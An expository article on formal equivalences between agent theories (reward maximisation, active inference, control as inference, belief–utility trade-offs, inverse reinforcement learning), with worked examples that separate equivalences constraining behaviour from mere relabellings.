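# Formal Equivalences Between Theories of Agents: Which Constrain Behaviour and Which Only Rename Terms

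## Agent frameworks and what it takes for two of them to be equivalent

In computer science and theoretical neuroscience, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions over time. Several mathematical frameworks describe such systems. Reinforcement learning models them as maximising reward. Active inference, which came from neuroscience, models them as minimising quantities called free energies, and control as inference treats choosing an action as calculating probabilities. The frameworks overlap a great deal, and researchers have published many proofs that one contains another or is another under a different name. Some of these proofs let researchers carry a theorem or an algorithm from one field to the other, while others show only that a quantity can be renamed.

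### Reward, value and belief

The standard setting of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines an MDP by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards, and a Q-value is the same quantity when a given action is taken first.

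Consider a robot in a hallway with two doors. Behind one door is a charger, worth a reward of 1; behind the other is an empty room, worth 0. Going through either door ends the episode. The robot can also spend a step walking over to a sign on the wall and choose a door from there. Suppose that it knows the charger is on the left, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. The best achievable value $V^*$ satisfies the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

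$$V^*(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\right].$$

The left door is worth 1, the right door 0, and the detour to the sign $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, so the optimal policy is to go left immediately.

Now take the knowledge away. The robot faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP), an MDP whose state the agent must infer from observations. It starts with even odds on the two doors, and the arrow on the sign points to the correct door three times out of four. What the robot has to work with is a belief state, its probability distribution over hidden states given everything it has observed and done. Bayes' rule updates that distribution. For a hidden state $h$ and data $d$,

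$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)},$$

so an arrow to the left raises the probability of "charger on the left" from $1/2$ to $(3/4 \times 1/2)/(1/2) = 3/4$. Guessing a door immediately has value 0.5, while reading the sign first has value $0.9 \times 0.75 = 0.675$. The robot should read the sign, even though nothing in the reward function mentions information. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, makes the general point that a preference for information arises by itself in sequential problems, without anyone building it into the utility function.

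The Bellman equation still holds under partial observability because the belief state can serve as the state. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, trace the equation to three conditions: some summary of the past must be enough to predict the next step, the total return must decompose step by step, and the method of averaging over uncertainty must be compatible with both decompositions. Ordinary expected reward meets all three conditions.

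### Measuring and approximating uncertainty

Entropy is a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, $H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$, in bits if the logarithm has base 2. The robot's belief has an entropy of 1 bit before it reads the sign and about 0.81 bits afterwards. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two match. Between the robot's new belief and its old one it comes to about 0.19 bits, whichever way the arrow points. This is the information gain of the sign, the expected change that an observation makes in the agent's beliefs. It equals the mutual information between the sign and the charger's location, that is, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, on average ($1 - 0.81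 = 0.19$).

Regularisers and empowerment also use these measures. A regulariser is an extra term in an objective that penalises some policies or beliefs, often those with a large KL divergence from a reference. Empowerment is the largest mutual information an agent can create between its actions and later states, a measure of its control. In the hallway, the robot's three actions lead reliably to three different places, so its one-step empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits.

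Bayes' rule needs $P(d)$, a sum over all hidden states, and in a large problem no computer can carry out that sum. Variational inference replaces it with a search: choose a family of manageable distributions $Q$, and find the member that minimises the variational free energy

$$F[Q] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(h) \,\|\, P(h \mid d)\big) - \log P(d).$$

The last term, $-\log P(d)$, is the surprise of the data under the model. Since the KL divergence is never negative, $F$ is an upper bound on surprise, and equals it exactly when $Q$ is the true posterior. Although the formula contains the posterior, it can be rearranged so that computing $F$ needs only the prior and the likelihood. An arrow to the left had probability $1/2$, so its surprise is 1 bit. The robot's free energy is about 1.21 bits if it ignores the arrow and stays at even odds, and 1 bit if it moves to the true posterior of three in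 four.

Active inference extends this scheme from perception to action. It derives from the free energy principle, neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that brains act to minimise surprise. An active inference agent has a model of a POMDP and a preference prior, a probability distribution that encodes goals by giving desired outcomes high probability. The agent plans by minimising expected free energy, which is expected departure from preferred outcomes minus expected information gain.

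Control as inference adds to an MDP the imaginary observation that "the agent succeeded", whose probability grows exponentially with reward. The agent computes which actions are probable given that observation, and the resulting policy spreads its probability over good actions. Rosas and colleagues place control as inference among objectives that trade expected reward against a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy.

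### Four meanings of "equivalent"

Two agent frameworks can be equivalent in their objectives, their best policies, the way they learn, or the range of behaviour they can describe. Proving one of these equivalences does not generally prove the others.

The simplest case is two objectives that are equal up to a constant or an increasing transformation, and so rank every pair of policies alike. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions in a given MDP give the same ordering of policies if and only if some combination of three operations turns one into the other: multiplying by a positive number, shifting reward among the possible next states without changing its expectation, and potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Along any trajectory the additions cancel in pairs,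 leaving a term that depends only on the starting state, which no policy can influence.

Having the same optimal policies is a weaker relation. Suppose the empty room gives a reward of 0.95 instead of 0. A robot that knows where the charger is should still go straight to it, but the ranking of its other options changes, since the empty room (0.95) now beats reading the sign and then charging (0.9). If the robot does not know where the charger is, even the best behaviour changes, and it should now guess immediately (worth 0.975) instead of reading the sign first (about 0.89). Two rewards with the same optimal policy in one problem can therefore have different ones in a very similar problem. Skalse and Abate reach a similar conclusion about methods that infer a reward from observed behaviour, where the remaining ambiguity is harmless in the original environment but rules out any guarantee in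 a new one.

A shared optimum may also leave behaviour undetermined. If there were a charger behind each door, an agent would earn the full reward however it divided probability between the doors. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this is normal for a language model trained on right-or-wrong verdicts. A model that always gives one particular correct answer scores the same as one that spreads its answers over all the correct ones.

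Even where the optimum is unique, two objectives that share it can learn differently. Let the robot train in two buildings, with a separate adjustable parameter $\theta$ for each, and let its chance of success in a building be $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At the start $p$ is 0.5 in the easy building and 0.01 in the hard one. One learner maximises the sum of the two success probabilities, the other the sum of their logarithms. Both objectives approach their maximum only as success becomes certain in both buildings. But gradient ascent moves each parameter in proportion to the slope of the objective, and the slopes are very different:

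| Objective | Formula for the slope | Easy building | Hard building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Sum of $\log p$ | $1-p$ | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The first learner does about 25 times as much work on the easy building as on the hard one, while the second does about twice as much on the hard building as on the easy one.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular training algorithms for language models all optimise an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer. The function is the probability itself for the classic REINFORCE algorithm, close to the logarithm for rejection sampling, and close to the arcsine of the square root for GRPO, a widely used method. They see no reason to prefer any of these to plain probability.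 They argue that the choice is superfluous with a flexible enough model and a global maximum, though they grant that it may affect the course of optimisation. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, measured that effect. Their method approximates the logarithmic objective with a one-line code change, and on mathematical reasoning tasks it used test-time samples up to 20 times more efficiently than GRPO. The two positions are compatible, since the first concerns the optimum and the second concerns models that have not reached it. The second is surely more relevant to anyone training a model with a finite budget.

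The claim about the optimum also depends on the policy being "flexible". Suppose the charger is on the left in nine buildings out of ten, there is no sign, and the robot must use a single probability $q$ of going left everywhere. Average success is highest at $q = 1$, but the average logarithm of success is highest at $q = 0.9$. The logarithm is an increasing function of success in each building, but the average of the logarithms is not an increasing function of the average success. The two objectives can therefore have different optima when the policy is this limited, a difference that a more flexible policy would hide.

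Two learning processes can also be equivalent, which is a stricter relation. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) compares two agents that use Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a table of estimated Q-values and, after each step, moves one entry towards the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. One agent receives shaping rewards from a potential $\Phi$. The other receives none, but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every entry for state $s$. The quantity $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ appears in both agents' error terms, through the reward for the first and through the starting table for the second. By induction, the same experiences change both tables by the same amounts. The tables therefore always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for all actions in a state, so any policy that depends only on differences between Q-values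 within a state will choose identically for both agents.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this result unrealistically strict, because the result compares learners on the same sequence of samples. This criticism seems too harsh, since two learners with the same past choose their next action with the same probabilities. In the same environment they therefore have the same distribution over training runs, even if any two particular runs differ. The restriction to values stored in a table is more serious, and Wiewiora leaves continuous state spaces for future work. Where the theorem applies, one can drop the shaping rewards and start from a different table instead, and should expect a badly chosen potential to slow learning just as a badly chosen starting table does. The starting table also matters when shaping stays in place. In a 25-by-25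 grid world, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that convergence depended on the initial Q-values even when the potential was the optimal value function.

The loosest relation holds when two frameworks can describe the same class of behaviours, provided the theorist may set their free parameters at will. This can mean very little. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so every agent maximises some reward. Translating active inference agents into reward maximisers in this sense is uninformative, because the same translation works for any system, even a falling stone. An additional assumption can make the relation more informative. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) assumes that the observed policy gives every optimal action some probability. Actions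 the agent never takes must then be suboptimal, which rules out the zero reward for any agent that never takes some available action. There is a related freedom in how beliefs are assigned. Rosas and colleagues describe transformations that change an agent's probabilities and utilities together but preserve its preferences, so no observer could tell the original agent from the transformed one by their choices.

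### Formal equivalence and sameness of content

Philosophers of science have discussed the same difficulty for theories in physics. The review *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall, 2018) gives empirical equivalence as the minimal requirement, meaning that the two theories make the same predictions wherever both apply. Clark Glymour argued in the 1970s that this is not enough, since two theories could make all the same predictions and still differ on what exists. He also required that each theory's terms be definable in the other, so that statements can be translated in both directions while preserving truth.

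Glymour compared two versions of Newtonian gravity. In the standard version, a gravitational field accelerates bodies. In the geometrised version, there is no such field, and bodies follow the straightest paths through a curved spacetime. The trajectories are the same in both, but several different fields correspond to a single curved spacetime, so the translation back is not unique. Glymour concluded that the theories are not equivalent. Weatherall objects that the same reasoning would separate two formulations of electromagnetism that physicists use interchangeably, because they already regard certain mathematically distinct potentials as representing the same physical situation. Whether the two theories of gravity are equivalent therefore depends on a prior decision about which descriptions count as the same. Reward functions require a similar decision. Infinitely many reward functions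 differ from one another only by potential shaping, and whether they express one goal or many depends on what one takes a reward to represent.

Lawrence Sklar raised the more basic objection that a formal translation can ignore what the theories are about. The mathematics of Brownian motion applies both to a grain of pollen in a fluid and to stock prices. Replacing "position" with "price" turns one theory into the other, but nobody would say that they are the same. Terms in agent frameworks can be swapped in the same way. In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) accept that a reward function could be read as the logarithm of a preference prior, or the reverse. They add that matching a distribution is a different aim from maximising reward, because a maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state, while a matcher divides its time among outcomes in proportion to their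 prior probability.

A parallel dispute concerns explanation. Advocates of Bayesian models of the mind, and of the free energy principle in particular, often present the power to unify many phenomena as a reason to think that the models explain them. Colombo and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Cognitive Science, Unification, and Explanation*, deny that the one follows from the other. Their main case is a formula for combining two noisy estimates of the same quantity, which weights each estimate by its reliability, the inverse of its variance $\sigma^2$. The combined estimate then has variance

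$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2\,\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2},$$

smaller than either variance alone. The formula fits people who judge an object's height by sight and touch, people who correct a reaching movement, and, with some exceptions, groups who pool their judgements. Nobody supposes that a committee and a visual cortex share a mechanism. The formula applies to all of them because it holds for any independent sources with normally distributed noise, and its success in so many places is due to the mathematics.

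This argument assumes that a good explanation of a cognitive phenomenon reveals something of the mechanism behind it. Someone who thinks that explaining is just deriving many facts from a few patterns can resist the argument, and Colombo and Hartmann do not take a side on which view of explanation is right. They also allow unification a more modest role in guiding research. If one model predicts behaviour in many tasks, it is reasonable to look for neural activity that corresponds to parts of the model, such as populations of neurons that represent how reliable each sense is. The later *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind* (Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann, 2018) goes further and argues that the Bayesian approach is no more unifying than its alternatives.

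### Three questions for any identity

An identity between theories can constrain behaviour if its terms are fixed before the behaviour is observed. In their experiment on sight and touch, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks measured the variance of judgements made with each sense separately, then used these measurements to predict the variance of the combined judgement. That prediction could have failed, and the corresponding prediction did fail in a later study of pairs of people with unequal eyesight. A prior or reward chosen to fit the behaviour provides no such test. Gershman remarks that if probabilities can be chosen to agree with utilities, planning by free energy is a notational variant of ordinary Bayesian decision theory, and that it makes distinctive predictions only when probabilities and utilities disagree.

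Minimising variational free energy is the same as exact Bayesian inference if the family of candidate distributions includes the true posterior. Practical algorithms usually restrict the family, for example by treating related variables as independent, and the resulting errors can make beliefs depend on the order in which data arrive. Gershman shows that predictive coding, the influential theory that the brain passes predictions down its hierarchy and errors up, follows from free energy minimisation only given a hierarchical model, independent Gaussian beliefs, a linear approximation and gradient descent. Evidence for predictive coding therefore supports the free energy principle combined with these assumptions, and only partly supports the principle itself.

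An equivalence between two agent frameworks is substantive if its terms are fixed independently of the behaviour to be explained and it either rules out some behaviour or yields a new bound or method. If it rules out no behaviour and yields no new result, it is only a relabelling. The observation that every agent maximises some reward, for example, excludes nothing. Wiewiora's theorem excludes any systematic difference in learning between the two agents it compares, and it allows known results about initial Q-values to be applied to the choice of a shaping potential. The same equation can be substantive or a relabelling, depending on where its prior or reward came from.

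## Rewriting rewards as probabilities

Most attempts to unify reward maximisation with probabilistic inference rest on one step, which turns a utility function into a probability distribution. Suppose that an agent's policy leads to outcome $i$ with probability $p_i$, and that the outcome has utility $u_i$ for the agent. (In a sequential problem an outcome is a whole trajectory, and its utility is the total reward.) Now define a second distribution by exponentiating the utilities and dividing by their sum:

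$$q_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{u_j}.$$

This $q$ is a preference prior, and it depends only on how much the agent values each outcome, however unlikely the outcome is to happen. Taking logarithms gives $u_i = \log q_i + \log Z$, and averaging both sides over the outcomes of the policy gives

$$\sum_i p_i u_i = \sum_i p_i \log q_i + \log Z = -H(p;q) + \log Z.$$

Here $H(p;q)$ is the cross-entropy, the average surprise under $q$ of outcomes drawn from $p$. The policy does not affect $Z$, so ranking policies from highest to lowest expected utility gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest cross-entropy.

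The proof needs only a fixed list of outcomes and a finite $Z$. It works for any utilities, so the identity rules out no behaviour that expected utility theory allows. Rosas and colleagues treat the identity as the formal basis of the preference priors in active inference. They separate it from the theory's larger claims, such as that all perception and action reduce to inference. Those claims are empirical, and the identity neither supports nor refutes them.

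### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

Take an agent that can reach three outcomes, with utilities 0, 1 and 2, and can give them any probabilities it likes. Then $Z = 1 + e + e^2 \approx 11.1$, and $q$ is about 0.09, 0.245 and 0.665. An expected utility maximiser always chooses the third outcome, and so does an agent that minimises cross-entropy. It may seem a small change to minimise the KL divergence to $q$ instead, which is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the policy's own outcomes:

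$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = H(p;q) - H(p).$$

But an agent that minimises this divergence sets $p$ equal to $q$, so it randomises and gets the worst outcome about 9% of the time. The table compares three policies, with information measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Policy | Expected utility | Cross-entropy | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the third outcome | 2 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
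| Match $q$ | 1.58 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Each outcome one time in three | 1 | 1.41 | 1.10 | 0.31 |

By the last column, the agent would rather draw an outcome at random than get the best one for certain. No expected utility maximiser could have that preference, because the expected utility of a lottery never exceeds the utility of its best prize. So minimising KL divergence is a different theory of behaviour from utility maximisation, whereas minimising cross-entropy is the same theory in different terms.

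Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, call the first an evidence objective and the second a divergence objective. (Their formula for the preference prior has a minus sign in the exponent, which would make the best outcomes the least probable, but they describe the opposite in the text.) In their simulation, the target was a two-humped sum of normal distributions with means 1 and 4, and an optimiser adjusted a predicted distribution of the same form. The prediction collapsed into a sharp spike at the target's highest point under the evidence objective, but reproduced both humps almost exactly under the divergence objective.

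The units of utility also affect the two objectives differently. In expected utility theory they are a convention, and multiplying every utility by the same positive number $\beta$ changes no choice. The same is true of minimising the cross-entropy, which equals $-\beta$ times the expected utility plus a constant when $q_i \propto e^{\beta u_i}$. For the KL minimiser, the units are part of the theory. If the utilities are 0, 2 and 4, it chooses the outcomes with probabilities of about 0.016, 0.117 and 0.867, and it now prefers getting the best outcome for certain (a divergence of 0.14) to a blind draw (1.04). If they are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the probabilities are about 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, so the agent barely favours the better outcomes. As $\beta$ grows, its behaviour approaches the maximiser's, and Millidge and colleagues note that the objectives become identical in the limit of a highly peaked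 target. Adding a constant to every utility changes neither agent's behaviour, because the constant cancels in $q$.

The KL minimiser's behaviour also depends on how the outcomes are counted. Suppose that the third outcome comes in two colours, and that the agent does not care which. The four outcomes then have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 2, and the probability of the third outcome under $q$, summed over both colours, rises from 0.665 to 0.80. The utility maximiser's behaviour does not change, but the KL minimiser takes the best outcome more often even though its preferences are the same. Fixing a reference distribution over outcomes in advance can prevent this, but it adds an assumption to the theory.

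The two objectives lead to the same choices when the agent cannot affect the entropy. If it cannot randomise and each action has only one possible outcome, then $H(p)$ is zero for every policy and both agents choose the third outcome. To distinguish the objectives, an experiment must therefore offer options that differ in how random their outcomes are.

Millidge and colleagues suggest one such case. When one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the worse option about one time in ten, although they would earn more by never choosing it. Psychologists call this probability matching, and Millidge and colleagues write that minimising a divergence produces precisely this behaviour. But if the only outcomes are "reward" and "no reward", it does so for only one preference prior. That prior must put exactly 82% on reward, because a person who matches receives a reward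 on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of trials. With 90% or more on reward, the agent always chooses the better option. Picking the figure of 82% after seeing the choices explains very little, but holding it fixed gives a risky prediction that matching will disappear when the two options pay off 70% and 30% of the time, since even the better option then pays off less than 82% of the time.

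### Utility as description length

John Wentworth's LessWrong post *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) interprets the identity in terms of data compression. The best code for outcomes drawn from a distribution $q$ uses $-\log_2 q_i$ bits for outcome $i$, so likely outcomes have short descriptions. The cross-entropy is the average number of bits needed to describe the actual outcomes in this code. Maximising expected utility amounts to making the world easy to describe in the same code. In Wentworth's example of building a house, the code assumes that there is probably a house, so a finished house has a shorter description than a pile of lumber.

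How compressible something is depends on the code. One commenter imagined someone who wants a wall with as many pigeonholes as possible, and so seems to want a more complicated wall. Wentworth answered that one should use a code that gives smooth walls even longer descriptions. A suitable code can turn any preference, including one for complexity, into a preference for short descriptions, so "compressible" here just means "preferred".

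Daniel Kokotajlo raised the problem of unlimited utility. A description cannot be shorter than zero bits, but someone who wants as many paperclips as possible can always gain more utility. If a world without paperclips takes ten bits to describe, and every extra paperclip must save at least one bit, no shorter description is left after ten paperclips. In the formula, $Z$ is infinite. Wentworth replied that one can cap the number of paperclips at $n$ and then let $n$ grow. All the descriptions become infinitely long, but the differences between their lengths converge. This standard method preserves the ranking of outcomes but not the distribution, because the numbers in $q$ no longer sum to one and so don't give the probability of any outcome.

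A commenter called localdeity objected to the link between optimising and compressing. Suppose the world has $2^{100}$ possible states, and someone hates a random quarter of them and likes the rest equally. Moving the world into the liked states shortens its description from 100 bits to 99.58, however much is at stake. Wentworth considered this a feature, since a person with such a large target is easy to satisfy. He added that utilities have no absolute scale, whereas compression gives a meaning to "large" and "small" changes. Counting states may provide such a scale, but the code lengths in his identity do not. As he points out in the post, each utility function has a family of codes, one for every positive multiplier of the utilities. If a liked state is worth 1 and a hated one 0, their descriptions differ by 1.44 bits with a multiplier of 1 and by 14.4 bits with a multiplier of 10, and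 the person's preferences don't determine which multiplier to use.

Wentworth also splits the cross-entropy into entropy plus KL divergence, and interprets the second term as "make the world look like this model". An anonymous commenter observed that an agent able to impose any distribution would pick the single best outcome, so the two terms are never balanced against each other. This holds in the three-outcome example, where the best policy has zero entropy and a divergence of 0.41, and the policy that matches $q$ exactly is worse.

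The post gets around this by adding irrelevant variables to the description to hold the entropy constant. Suppose each policy in the example comes with a three-way spinner that is just random enough to bring the total entropy to $\log 3$, and the target distribution treats the spinner's three results as equally likely. The KL divergence for outcome and spinner together is then 0.41 for always choosing the third outcome and 0.83 for matching $q$. These are the cross-entropies in the table, so minimising KL divergence on the larger description maximises utility on the smaller one. The construction is correct, but it works by adding back the entropy that the KL divergence had subtracted.

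Wentworth guessed that Karl Friston had probably said all this already. Another commenter, mattmacdermott, confirmed it: the cross-entropy is one of the two terms of Friston's expected free energy, and Friston often constructs a preference prior by exponentiating a utility function. The compression reading will add something only if it makes theorems easier to find or prove. According to Thomas Kwa, Wentworth was aiming for a theorem that a system which steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a model of the world and a search process. Wentworth had not proved it, and Kwa offered $5,000 to the first person to state and prove a precise version. Such a theorem would constrain what agents are like inside, which the identity alone cannot do.

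### Trading belief against desire

Some readers of the post connected it with Jeffrey–Bolker rotations, a way of exchanging belief for desire that goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The commenter AlexMennen could not see the connection, with good reason. The exponential identity builds $q$ from the utilities alone and leaves the agent's beliefs $p$ unchanged, while a rotation changes both beliefs and utilities.

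Rotations are possible because expected utility, $\sum_i u_i p_i$, is symmetric in utilities and probabilities. Rosas and colleagues call this freedom "object duality", and they describe two further dualities that concern how an agent averages over uncertainty. In the simplest case of object duality, the utilities are non-negative and swap roles with the probabilities. Dividing the utilities by their sum gives the new probabilities, and multiplying the old probabilities by the same sum gives the new utilities. The expectation stays the same, but the agent's actions now affect its utilities rather than its probabilities, which is an odd way to describe acting on the world.

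A rotation mixes the two more gradually. Choose numbers $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta$ such that $g(u) = \alpha + \beta u$ is positive for every outcome, and set

$$p_i' = \frac{g(u_i)\,p_i}{\sum_j g(u_j)\,p_j}, \qquad u_i' = \frac{u_i}{g(u_i)}.$$

The factor $g(u_i)$ cancels in each product of probability and utility, so only the denominator remains. If the old expected utility of an option is $E$, the new one is

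$$E' = \frac{E}{\alpha + \beta E}.$$

This increases with $E$, so every option keeps its place in the ranking.

With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the utilities of the same three outcomes change from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1/2 and 2/3. Suppose each agent must choose between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. The original agent values the gamble at 1.2 and the sure thing at 1, so it takes the gamble. The second agent values the sure thing at 0.5. Its probability of winning the gamble is $(3 \times 0.6)/(3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.4) \approx 0.82$, so it values the gamble at $0.82 \times 2/3 \approx 0.55$ and also takes it. If only the utilities had changed, the gamble would have been worth 0.4 and the agent would have refused it. The second agent values the best outcome less relative to the middle one but thinks it more likely,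 and the two differences cancel. Financial traders do something similar when they price derivatives with "risk-neutral" probabilities, which are adjusted to account for investors' dislike of risk.

The second agent's beliefs are peculiar, however, because they depend on what it has at stake. Suppose the gamble pays the best outcome if an event with a probability of 60% happens and the worst if it doesn't, and a second gamble reverses these payoffs. By the formula, the second agent's probability for the event is 82% when it takes the first gamble and 33% when it takes the second.

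Whether this disqualifies the second description depends on the theory of decision. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out the theory in which it is legitimate. Preferences there hold between propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". The utility $U$ of a proposition is the average utility of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. Bolker proved exactly how far such preferences determine beliefs and utilities. Write $\mu$ for probability and $\nu$ for probability times utility. A second pair represents the same preferences if and only if

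$$\nu' = a\nu + b\mu, \qquad \mu' = c\nu + d\mu, \qquad ad - bc > 0,$$

where the new probabilities $\mu'$ must be positive and the certain proposition must still have probability 1. Dividing one equation by the other gives the new utility, $U' = (aU+b)/(cU+d)$. The condition $ad - bc > 0$ ensures that $U'$ increases with $U$. Ordinary expected utility theory allows only the case $c = 0$, in which probabilities stay fixed and utilities change their zero and their unit.

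In *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*, Demski (2018) draws each proposition as an arrow with horizontal part $\mu$ and vertical part $\nu$, so the transformation rotates the arrows. In his example, a traveller must go left or right and is equally likely to be in either of two worlds. In the first world, the left path leads to a golden city (+1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In the second, the left path leads to a swamp (−0.5) and the right path to a pleasant village (+0.5). The traveller prefers to go left, which has an expected value of 0.25, compared with −0.25 for going right. After a 30-degree rotation, he still prefers left, and the expected values are 0.97 and 0.29. But he now assigns the golden-city world a probability of 25% if he goes left and 69% if he goes right, as though his choice of path were evidence about which world he is in.

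In the comments on the post, Demski called the correlation weird but regarded axioms that exclude it as "cheating". A commenter replied that a traveller who considers the two worlds equally likely whichever path he takes cannot assign just any probabilities, and the rotated ones do conflict with that belief. The best-known axioms that exclude such correlations are those of the statistician Leonard Savage. In his theory, each state of the world has a probability that does not depend on the agent's act. The theory determines beliefs more tightly because it uses more data, namely the agent's preferences over every way of attaching prizes to states. Broome points out that many of these are causally impossible. For example, the agent must have a view on a gamble in which a coin toss decides whether tomorrow is sunny, which no coin toss can do. If an observer can offer both of the gambles on the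 60% event, it seems perverse to say that the agent's belief about the event changes with the prize. The rotation is harder to dismiss for preferences that nobody can test with such gambles.

Even in Jeffrey's theory, preferences do determine probabilities uniquely in one case. If utilities have no upper and no lower limit, $cU + d$ stays positive everywhere only when $c = 0$. This is little help to an observer because, as Broome notes, it is unclear what distinguishes these preferences from others that merely have no best and no worst option.

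### Utilities that depend on the state

Savage's axioms exclude the rotations, but they leave another way of trading belief against desire. Let $\pi(s)$ be the probability of state $s$ and $u(x)$ the utility of prize $x$. Choose any positive number $\gamma(s)$ for each state and replace the two by

$$\pi'(s) = \frac{\gamma(s)\,\pi(s)}{\sum_t \gamma(t)\,\pi(t)}, \qquad u'(x,s) = \frac{u(x)}{\gamma(s)}.$$

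The factor again cancels in every product, and the expected utility of every gamble changes in the same proportion. Because the factor now depends on the state rather than the prize, each event has the same probability in every gamble, but a prize may be worth more in one state than in another.

Suppose that the pound will be worth either $1.50 or $1.00 next month, and that Ann, who values each extra unit of money equally, is indifferent between winning a dollar if the pound is high and winning a dollar if it is low. An analyst who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases concludes that she gives a high pound a probability of 50%. A second analyst assumes instead that a pound is worth the same to her in both cases. Ann would treat a prize of one pound as $1.50 if the pound is high and $1.00 if it is low, so this analyst concludes that she gives a high pound odds of 3 to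 2, or a probability of 60%. Both analysts predict every choice she makes, in either currency.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane drew attention to this problem in 1990. Once utility may depend on the state, no single subjective probability works for all decisions regardless of the currency of the payments. Savage obtains a unique probability by adopting the convention that some prizes have the same utility in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that his axioms do not imply this convention and calls it "devoid of behavioral content". An agent may well have definite degrees of belief, and may satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but its choices cannot show whether its degrees of belief match the probabilities in Savage's representation.

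Watching Ann learn would not help either. If she hears news that is twice as likely when the pound is going to be high, the first analyst's odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, and the second's from 3:2 to 3:1. The odds still differ by the same factor, and the analysts still predict the same choices. The analysts have less freedom than in the theorems where any behaviour can be fitted by some prior or reward, because Ann's preferences must be coherent and stay the same throughout. But an observer still cannot infer her beliefs from her choices alone. Deciding between the analysts requires other evidence, such as a reason to think that money matters equally to her in both cases, or a record of the information on which she based her opinion.

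## Explaining any behaviour by choosing the prior or the reward

Unlike the two analysts of Ann's coherent preferences, a theorist who picks the reward after seeing the behaviour can explain any behaviour at all. Take any policy $\pi$ that chooses one action in each state, and pay 1 for that action and 0 for every other:

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

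Under the reward $R_\pi$, an agent that follows $\pi$ receives 1 at every step and would receive less by departing from it, so $\pi$ is the only optimal policy. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses this reward in an argument about human preferences. In the hallway example, a robot that knows where the charger is but always walks into the empty room is optimal under the reward for entering empty rooms. If the robot's behaviour depends on earlier events, the theorist can include the history in the state. The assumption that an agent takes each optimal action at least some of the time excludes the zero reward but not $R_\pi$.

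A similar recipe works for agents that randomise. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that maximises its reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices, and therefore takes every action with some probability. They prove that for any such policy $\pi$, and for any numbers $v(s)$ one cares to assign to the states, exactly one reward makes $\pi$ optimal and $v$ its value function:

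$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

With $v = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, the reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability. If the robot goes left 80% of the time, right 15% and to the sign 5%, the rewards are −0.22, −1.90 and −3.00, which only restate those percentages on a different scale.

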